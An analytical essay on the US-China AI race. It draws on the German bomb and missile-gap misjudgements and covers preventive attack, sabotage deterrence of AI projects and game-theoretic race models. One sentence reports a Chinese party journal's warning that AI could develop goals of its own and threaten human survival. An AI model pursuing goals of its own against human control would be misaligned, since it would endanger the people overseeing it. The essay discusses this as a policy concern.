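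The evidence on bargaining power is thin. In May 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could have productive talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief. Bessent had an interest in saying so, and the two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan. The same talks suggest that a leader can use its technology as leverage only while the follower wants to buy it. The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any, because the Chinese government was steering them towards domestic suppliers.

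## How well anyone can tell who is ahead

A lead gives a country bargaining power only if its rival believes the lead exists, and governments have badly misjudged their rivals' technology before. During the Second World War, American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared a German lead that did not exist. Fifteen years later, American officials worried about a Soviet lead in long-range missiles when the United States was probably ahead.

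### The German bomb

Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, dates the peak of American fears to mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and would act on the same ideas. He also wanted to speed up his own work, and the warning helped his case.

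The Germans had the same ideas, but at about the time the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans decided that it would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, did not accept this as final. He replied in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that reports of German uranium supplies still needed explaining.

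The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, found much better evidence in November 1944, when it captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who years later called this evidence irrefutable. He was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves seems to have had some doubts until the Allies seized Germany's materials and scientists in spring 1945.

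By then the project had other purposes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter. According to *Rotblat Account*, many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some because they hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly, and others because they feared for their careers. Rotblat recalled hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

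Americans then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, writes that they expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, almost four years after the Soviets tested one.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later claimed that his country was mass-producing the missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reproduces the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960. The second column gives the number of launchers that later analysis found.

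| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Analysts could see that the Soviets were testing the missile and assumed that they would deploy it widely. But when the agencies reviewed about 95 possible launch sites in 1960, they could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to miss. Air Force intelligence answered that the United States was failing to collect the evidence. This was possible, because American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

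The Air Force would also have gained the most from a large Soviet threat, since it wanted money for its missiles and bombers. In August 1960 it forecast about 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. But even 50 was more than ten times the actual number, so bias explains only part of the error.

Satellites supplied most of the missing evidence. The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended U-2 flights over their territory. That August, the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

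By September 1961, American analysts had good coverage of more than half the territory where the missiles were most likely to be. Their new estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, confirmed that the Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first missile. That missile was too cumbersome, and they were waiting for a better one.

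The September estimate was still too high for 1961, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the actual number, 91. Once analysts could see which sites were under construction, they could predict the next two years quite well.

### Why an AI lead is harder to see

Photographs could settle the argument about missiles because each missile needed a large launch site that took at least a year and a half to build. An AI lead can't be measured by counting anything so visible. A new training method may exist only in some code and a few people's heads, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how much of its computing power is going into the next model.

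Even a perfect count of a follower's chips would leave a lot of uncertainty about how far behind it is. Suppose an observer can't tell whether the follower uses a fifth or three-fifths of its chips to develop its next model. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, this threefold range equals about five months of progress. If the efficiency of the follower's methods is also uncertain by a factor of four, that adds six months. The total of 11 months is longer than the three- to seven-month lag measured in recent tests.

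Testing a released model is much easier than photographing a missile site, since anyone can do it. But developers can train for public tests, and open-weight models have done worse on private tests. Testing also can't rule out that a company has a better model it hasn't released. Groves had the same problem when he could not prove that there was no German bomb.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The United States took about four years to work out whether the missile gap was real, and a six-month lead in AI could appear and disappear several times in that period.

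Spies may be better than satellites at revealing who is ahead. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks American developers probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical work. Chinese companies publish more of their models, but foreign agencies may find the companies harder to infiltrate. China might therefore be better able to judge the American lead than the United States is.

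Good information doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. Delaney points out that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could know what American companies are doing and still be surprised by the result. The Germans made a similar mistake in 1942, when they understood the science behind an atomic bomb but didn't think anyone could build one in time to affect the war.

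### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Mistakes about who is ahead matter most if governments are prepared to attack because of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that comes too close to giving a rival dominance, and that these threats will deter states from seeking it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold replies that neither side could reliably tell when a project was that close.

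Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and sabotage it. Or American spies might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too much on counting chips and data centres, when better algorithms could matter as much. A rival would also have to watch at least a dozen American developers, and spies sent to monitor a project might steal its methods.

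Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published V3, which almost matched GPT-4o. So people were surprised partly because they hadn't paid attention to public evidence, and better spying would not have fixed that.

False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their job. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough this year, and that an agency would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the rival were close and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then be right only about 32 percent of the time, because the rival probably isn't close to begin with. The agency could demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real breakthroughs.

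Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. (Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the original proposal.) They also cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to act. They think the threat of sabotage would improve visibility by giving states a reason to accept inspections.

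Their first reply is only partly convincing, because a policy of sabotage makes the misjudgement more dangerous, even though the race may create it. Groves's doubts about Germany kept an American project going, but similar doubts under this policy could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to hide its work, at least until inspections are in place.

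The second reply depends on how fast the rival can find out what is happening. British intelligence took about 18 months to conclude that Germany had no serious atomic bomb project. If superintelligence took three years to build, the rival would probably have time to detect the work and respond. If it took three months, the rival would need a spy inside the company or an inspection system that was already running.

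### Who has reason to mislead

Many claims about who is ahead come from people who would gain if others believed them. An AI company raising money wants to look as if it is ahead or soon will be. The same company may want the government to think foreign competitors are close behind, so that the government restricts their access to chips. Anthropic's case for tighter export controls, for example, depends partly on Chinese developers having stayed close.

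Chinese companies have mixed motives too. They want customers to think their models are nearly as good as American ones, but looking weak may help them get government support.

American officials may claim a large lead when negotiating and a shrinking one when they want a bigger budget. A follower that fears sabotage or tighter export controls would prefer its rival to underestimate it, and Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI look weaker. But a follower won't necessarily understate its progress. Khrushchev was also behind, and he exaggerated Soviet strength. A follower is more likely to do this if it thinks looking weak would invite pressure.

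### How China sees the gap

In January 2026, several leading Chinese researchers were pessimistic about catching up with American companies. At a summit in Beijing, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said the American lead might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers blamed limited computing capacity and American export controls. Two Chinese AI companies had just gone public, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026), so it was an awkward time to admit weakness, which makes the remarks somewhat more credible.

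By October, the state newspaper was much more confident. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure doesn't contradict Lin, because a follower can stay close for years without overtaking. It fits less well with Tang's warning, as does the lag between public models, which has not clearly grown since January. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

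Chinese officials don't usually describe AI as a race to AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that they concentrate on getting AI into every level of the economy in a form the state can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this approach with an American obsession with AGI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said China wanted a leading role in setting global standards. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, writes that the government's message there was about open-source and "inclusive" AI.

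State media also object to the idea of a race. Liang (2026) asks in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, whether the leading powers can compete without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation. In an essay published by Fudan University, a Chinese scholar argues that the United States has moved from restricting China's access to technology to contesting control of the global AI ecosystem. The scholar says the main American aim is to get other countries to use American chips, models and standards.

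These sources are weak evidence of what the leadership believes in private. A government secretly racing to AGI might also deny it. But China also has a better chance in a contest over adoption than in a race to AGI. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.

Chinese views on AGI may be changing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. In November 2026, an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) translates the key term and notes that the article does not call for slowing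 down. jacquesthibs also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

The post's author thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence far beyond it. If so, Chinese companies may expect a small lead to stay small, while some American companies expect it to compound. The two countries could then agree on who is ahead and by how many months, but disagree on whether the lead matters. An American government that assumed China saw the race the same way would repeat Compton's mistake.

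### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that if uncertainty is dangerous, it might be better to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects powerful AI but no one knows how close a rival is. States that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst, and may decide to strike before they fall behind. Kreps points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other.

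Kreps proposes a race that is both fast and fairly open. Rivals could see each other's test results, scale of training and other signs of progress, but governments and companies would not have to publish their models. She also hopes AGI would help by predicting how each side would react in a crisis. She accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides, and that governments might trust AI predictions too much.

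Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself a danger. Competition pushes companies to cut corners, and he notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. The Cold War became more stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and communication between the two sides. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, leaving no time for such work. A government might then attack on incomplete information because it feared waiting too long.

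Their timelines also differed. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Fifteen years of suspicion would be a strong reason to hurry, much stronger than two years would be. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

Faster progress also makes old information less useful. If a government's information about its rival's AI is six months old, the rival will have improved far more since then if capability doubles every month than if it doubles every year. A faster race would end sooner, but each side would know much less about the other during it.

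Kreps's argument about openness is stronger. Belief in the missile gap ended because satellites let the United States see what the Soviet Union had built. This happened years before the Soviets had a large missile force. A slower race with the same openness would give governments more time to check what they saw. But openness may be harder to get than speed, because competition rewards companies for moving fast and keeping their methods secret.

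## How beliefs about a lead change what states do

A lead in AI can change a rival's behaviour before the leader has used it, because the rival acts on what it thinks the lead will become. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the risk of war depends less on the actual pace and effects of AGI than on what decision-makers believe about them. Fearon may be right that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, but a government that believed otherwise might still attack a rival's data centres.

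Beliefs about a lead respond to facts, and Delaney expects China to be roughly right about whether an American superintelligence would leave it powerless. But governments have misjudged their rivals' technology for years at a time, and in a fast race a mistake lasting only a few months could start a war.

Fear of a rival isn't enough to cause a war. Mueller points out that leaders must also decide that force is worth the risk. Many governments have feared or hated each other, yet wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years.

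### Why a state might attack before it weakens

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The usual explanation is the commitment problem, which Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and the political scientist Robert Powell later developed. War is destructive, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. They may fight anyway if one is getting stronger and can't credibly promise to respect the settlement later.

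Suppose two countries, a leader in AI and a follower, dispute something worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 10. The follower has a 50 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 40 points to it. It expects the leader's AI to cut that chance to 20 percent next year, when fighting would be worth only 10. A settlement today that gave the follower 45 points and the leader 55 would be better for both than war. But next year the leader could break the settlement and offer 10 points, and the follower could do no better by fighting. If the follower expects this, it will fight now.

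The leader could avoid the war by giving the follower at least 30 points in advance, but only if the leader couldn't take them back later. That is hard to guarantee to a country that expects the leader to become overwhelmingly strong. If the follower expected its chance of winning to fall only to 45 percent, 5 points would be enough. The problem is therefore worst when a state expects a large and rapid shift in power. A follower that expects to stay six months behind, with little effect on its security, has much less reason to attack than one that expects the lead to compound.

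Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That could solve the problem eventually, but the follower needs a promise it can trust before the leader has AGI.

### An example of the decision to attack

A simple inequality, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on belief. A state attacks its rival's AI project if:

s × q × L > k

Here q is the probability the state assigns to the rival's lead becoming decisive, and L is what the state would lose if it does. The chance that an attack would prevent that loss is s, and k is what the state would lose by attacking, including losses from retaliation. With L at 100, k at 20 and s at 0.3, the state attacks once q passes 0.67.

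| Situation | s | L | k | State attacks once q passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Rival disperses and protects its data centres | 0.15 | 100 | 20 | Never |
| Rival threatens heavier retaliation | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | Never |
| Rival convinces the state that it would lose less | 0.3 | 50 | 20 | Never |
| State considers cheap, covert sabotage instead | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 |

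The actual lead isn't a term in the inequality, so it can affect the decision only through evidence that changes the state's beliefs. In the earlier example of an intelligence agency that sometimes gives false alarms, one alarm raised the chance that a rival was close to a decisive breakthrough from 5 to 32 percent, which isn't enough for the state to attack in the starting case. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance to 81 percent, and the state would attack. About one in five attacks based on that evidence would hit a rival that wasn't close. If both alarms came from the same mistaken source, the second should hardly change q, but a frightened government might treat it as independent evidence anyway.

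The middle rows correspond to Mueller's three ways of preventing an attack: protecting the AI, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. The last row shows why small attacks are harder to prevent. As Mueller points out, a low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attempt has some downside. Threats don't help much either if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. Small attacks tend to do less damage, but they can escalate into large ones.

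The inequality leaves out the option of waiting. A state that could attack just as easily next month has good reason to gather more evidence first, unless it thinks the rival's project will soon be beyond its reach. A state that believes AI is advancing very fast is therefore more likely to attack, even if q stays the same.

### Which beliefs raise the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

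Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of their paper. Two of them, the effectiveness and cost of preventive action, are s and k in the example. The other two, the kind of shift in power that leaders expect and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable, determine q and L. The risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the risk depends on whether national leaders believe in AGI at all. If they expect it to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they will feel they have time to catch up.

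The leader is more likely to attack, even though the follower has more to fear. One possible reason is that a follower has to act on a forecast, whereas a country that already has AGI knows what the AGI can do and may be able to use it for sabotage. Its q and s could therefore both be higher. These conclusions come from reasoning about scenarios, because no country has AGI and none is known to have attacked another to stop it from building AGI.

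China might not want to attack even if it expected to come second. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case they would expect to lose little by coming second. Sabotage would also cut off the research they hoped to copy.

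There is a little evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage makes officials more aggressive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after AGI had been developed. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. People might not do in a real crisis what they recommend in an exercise, but these participants faced the same scenario and differed in what they believed about the technology.

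Public statements can strengthen a rival's fears. According to Rendall and colleagues, in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do. He recognises that the American government has little influence over this, because companies have strong incentives to make AGI sound transformative to attract investment. If a foreign government takes such claims literally, people outside the company bear most of the risk.

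A more recent case shows how a statement can become more alarming as it spreads. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically give the United States or China dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Its executive summary recommends a simulated exercise on when and how the United States might try to keep China from building AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. An AI-generated OECD entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting military strikes, which is much more threatening than recommending an exercise. An official in Beijing who read only the entry would have reason to think an American attack more likely.

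Fear of falling behind could also make nuclear war more likely, even if no one attacks an AI project. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state that is losing ground might automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet system for retaliating after its leaders' deaths is a precedent. Even if the leading state couldn't carry out a disarming strike, fear of one could make the weaker state quick to fire in a crisis.

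### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) propose using the fear of a decisive lead to prevent a race. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. States would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort.

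In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford explains that the proposal starts from the claim that superintelligence could let its first owner dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, so a country such as China would rather risk war than let a rival build it first. The threat of sabotage can deter only if both governments believe something close to this. If China's leaders don't believe it, they have no reason to threaten sabotage, and if American leaders think China doesn't believe it, they have no reason to take the threat seriously. Deterrence therefore depends more on these beliefs than on whether superintelligence would really give its owner that much power.

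The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the first to criticise the proposal, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Like Arnold, they also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They therefore don't expect the threat to slow AI progress.

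The proposal partly answers the first objection by relying on cyberattacks before missiles. Sabotage doesn't have to destroy a country's AI industry if corrupting a few important training runs would delay the leading project. But the attacker would probably have to repeat the sabotage, and each attempt would help the victim improve its defences. On intelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that the threat would encourage states to accept inspections.

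The lack of a clear threshold might even strengthen deterrence. Mueller observes that a state can safely go right up to an explicit red line, whereas a vaguer threat may discourage it from going anywhere near the line. But a leader who doesn't know where the line is may cross it by accident. That seems a serious problem here, because ordinary commercial progress in AI could look like a bid for dominance.

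Mueller also notes that a leader might threaten to damage the follower's AI if the follower damaged the leader's, but a state that is losing the race might welcome such an exchange. A follower with one eleventh of the leader's compute would remove most of its disadvantage if both sides lost their data centres. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the follower might not believe that the leader would risk a war over a data centre.

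Better security would make it more dangerous to deter AI projects by threatening to attack them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes. A leader that protected its model weights from theft might therefore leave its rival to choose between accepting the lead and starting an open war.

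*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) nevertheless recommends making American AI harder to damage, so that the country could withstand an attack, and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Protecting AI in this way conflicts with the idea of keeping data centres vulnerable so that a rival feels safe. Protection threatens others less than missiles do, and it doesn't require anyone to identify when a rival's lead is about to become decisive.

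### Why both sides might race

Believing that a lead is valuable can make two countries race even if both would prefer not to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The country that does so receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected loss from a catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than half.

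| Choices | Expected payoff | If A = 100, B = 20, c = 10, x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.5A + 0.5B each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c for that country | 66 |
| | xA + (1 − x)B − c for the careful one | 34 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c each | 50 each |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the other is careful, and 50 instead of 34 if the other accelerates. They both accelerate and end up with 50, although they would each have had 60 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever:

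(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side, which is 16 in the example, is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If c were 20 instead of 10, a country that accelerated alone would get 56, which is less than 60, so if both countries were being careful, neither would have a reason to accelerate. But accelerating would still be the best reply to a rival that accelerated. The countries would then need to trust each other, but they wouldn't be tempted to accelerate alone. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence presents this kind of trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

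A government's estimate of A − B is its belief about the strategic returns to being first. In the example, if a government lowers its estimate of A from 100 to 60, its expected gain from accelerating alone falls from 16 to 8, below the cost of 10, even if the technology hasn't changed. If governments expected a follower to catch up within six months and recover most of the benefit, they would estimate B to be close to A and have little reason to race.

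The model assumes that both countries have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that one thinks A is 100 and the other thinks it is 60. The first accelerates regardless of what the other does. The second would prefer that both develop carefully, but if it knows the first will accelerate, it accelerates too, because it expects 30 points from accelerating and 22 from being careful. In this case, one government's exaggerated belief in the value of a lead is enough to make both race.

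Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In the version where each country sticks to its choice, both can remain careful if:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns each round if both are careful, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With the earlier numbers, restraint is worthwhile only if C exceeds F by at least 0.7 points when the chance of AGI arriving is 10 percent, and by at least 6 points when it is 50 percent. So believing that AGI is near makes restraint harder. F may well be higher than C, because a company that releases better models sooner usually earns more. Countries could still cooperate if each threatened to accelerate permanently once the other did, provided that AGI was far enough away and each could detect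 cheating.

A large shared danger doesn't necessarily prevent a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. If a disarming nuclear strike has a 10 percent chance of working, it is worthwhile only if the attacker values success at more than nine times the damage from retaliation. More destructive weapons therefore make attack less attractive. In the paper's model of the AGI race, waiting doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when a player deploys AGI.

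That conclusion depends on the rival going ahead anyway. It matches the RAND model when the other country accelerates, because c is then the same whatever the first country does. If both might hold back, the danger matters, and agreeing to be careful is worth c to each of them. Someone who thinks the rival can't be stopped will see the danger as a reason to hurry, while someone who expects the rival to reciprocate will see it as a reason to slow down.

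The choice also changes if countries can sabotage each other. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China both choose sabotage, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Adding AI-enabled weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers that build up over time. These results are less hopeful than MAIM, whose supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make actual sabotage unnecessary.

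### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Mistaken beliefs can cause a race, but Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that a race becomes more dangerous the more teams know about their own and each other's skill. In their model, several teams of differing skill each choose how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The chance of a disaster is the share of the safety work that the winner skipped.

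Suppose two teams each think the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and the most skilled team possible could do all the safety work and still tie with the least skilled team possible doing none. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both do half of the safety work, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

If two teams know each other's skill, the weaker one will skip as much safety work as it takes to win. The stronger team can do only as much safety work as its lead allows. If it is ahead by a tenth of the possible range, it does a tenth of the safety work, and the chance of a disaster is 90 percent. A lead of nine-tenths reduces this to 10 percent. Large leads are less common than small ones, so the chance of a disaster averages 67 percent over all possible pairs of teams.

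In the earlier model, the team with even a tiny advantage in performance always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager varied how decisive a small advantage is in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals that discover they are far apart in capability compete less fiercely, while rivals that discover they are close cut more corners. They also found that making capabilities public is safer than letting each side know only its own, except when races are highly decisive.

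The two results are consistent, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed the most decisive race possible. They also show when Kreps's proposal for a fast but open race would be likely to work. Measured leads in AI are short, so countries and companies in an open race would mostly learn that they are close to each other. That might make them cut corners if they thought a one-month lead could decide everything, but they could see little reason to panic if they thought AI would bring gradual gains.

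Both models cover only how information affects safety. They leave out preventive attacks, which secrecy could make more likely because a government might wrongly believe that a rival has a decisive lead. In a close race between nuclear-armed states, accurate information might increase the risk of an accident while reducing the risk of a war.

### What belief can do without a real lead

Some effects of a lead need only belief, while others require better AI. It also matters who holds the belief.

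| Effect | Whose belief is enough to cause it |
|---|---|
| More money for a company that seems to be ahead | Investors' |
| A race between governments | One government's, if the other responds |
| Concessions to the apparent leader | The rival's |
| A preventive attack | The attacker's |
| Faster research | Nobody's; the AI has to do the work |
| Victory in a war | Nobody's; the weapons have to work |

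Concessions are the most fragile effect of belief in a lead. A rival might back down because it thought the leader could shut off its power grid, even if the leader had no such ability. But the bluff would fail the first time the rival resisted and its power stayed on. False claims about ordinary model quality fail sooner, because anyone can test a released model. A false claim to be able to find every nuclear submarine could last for years, since neither side could safely test it. But the rival would probably respond by building more submarines or missiles, so even a successful bluff could leave the leader facing a better-armed opponent.

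A false belief about relative AI capability can cause a war, but it doesn't make a state more able to win. A leader that overestimated its AI might attack and discover too late that the rival could still retaliate. The rival could also underestimate the leader's AI. Rendall and colleagues describe how a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If both sides made these mistakes, both could go to war expecting to do well.

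Beliefs about AI capability influence politics more than research. A company may convince investors that its AI can do the work of its researchers, but the AI will improve the company's next model only as much as its real abilities allow. A government that believes the claim may spend more, restrict exports or prepare for sabotage. These policies would affect its rival even if automated research proved disappointing.

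### Whether a false belief can create a real lead

Investment is the main way a false belief about a lead can become true. Suppose two companies are equally good, but investors think one is ahead and give it enough money to buy twice as much compute as the other. By the earlier formula, in which effective compute grows 16-fold a year, that would eventually give it a real lead of about three months, which could attract more money.

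The belief has to last long enough for this to work. A new data centre can take a year or more to build, while companies release new models every few months, so investors would have several chances to find out that the favoured company wasn't ahead. They might not change their minds, because differences of a few months are hard to measure. If they did change their minds, the company would keep the chips it had already paid for but could struggle to pay for the rest.

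A fixed advantage in compute gives only a constant lead. For investment to make the lead compound, each improvement would have to attract enough money to increase the leader's compute relative to its competitors' again. Competitors could interrupt this by raising money themselves, since investors who think AI is valuable may fund several companies at once.

Between countries, the more familiar pattern is that a false belief helps the side that thinks it is behind. Fear of a German bomb helped motivate the United States to build its own, and fear of a Soviet lead in missiles helped justify a large expansion of American forces. A country that is behind in AI and exaggerates its strength could likewise persuade the leader to spend more and pull further ahead. The leader takes a similar risk when it boasts, because the country behind may stop treating AI as a commercial technology and start a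 national project.

Extra money doesn't always produce a lead. In 1982, Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers capable of reasoning, and fear of falling behind helped win support for a large American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Neither country got the intelligent machines it had hoped for, because the methods of the time weren't good enough. Today's AI companies have much better evidence that more compute produces better models, so spending prompted by a mistaken belief about who is ahead is more likely to produce a real lead now.
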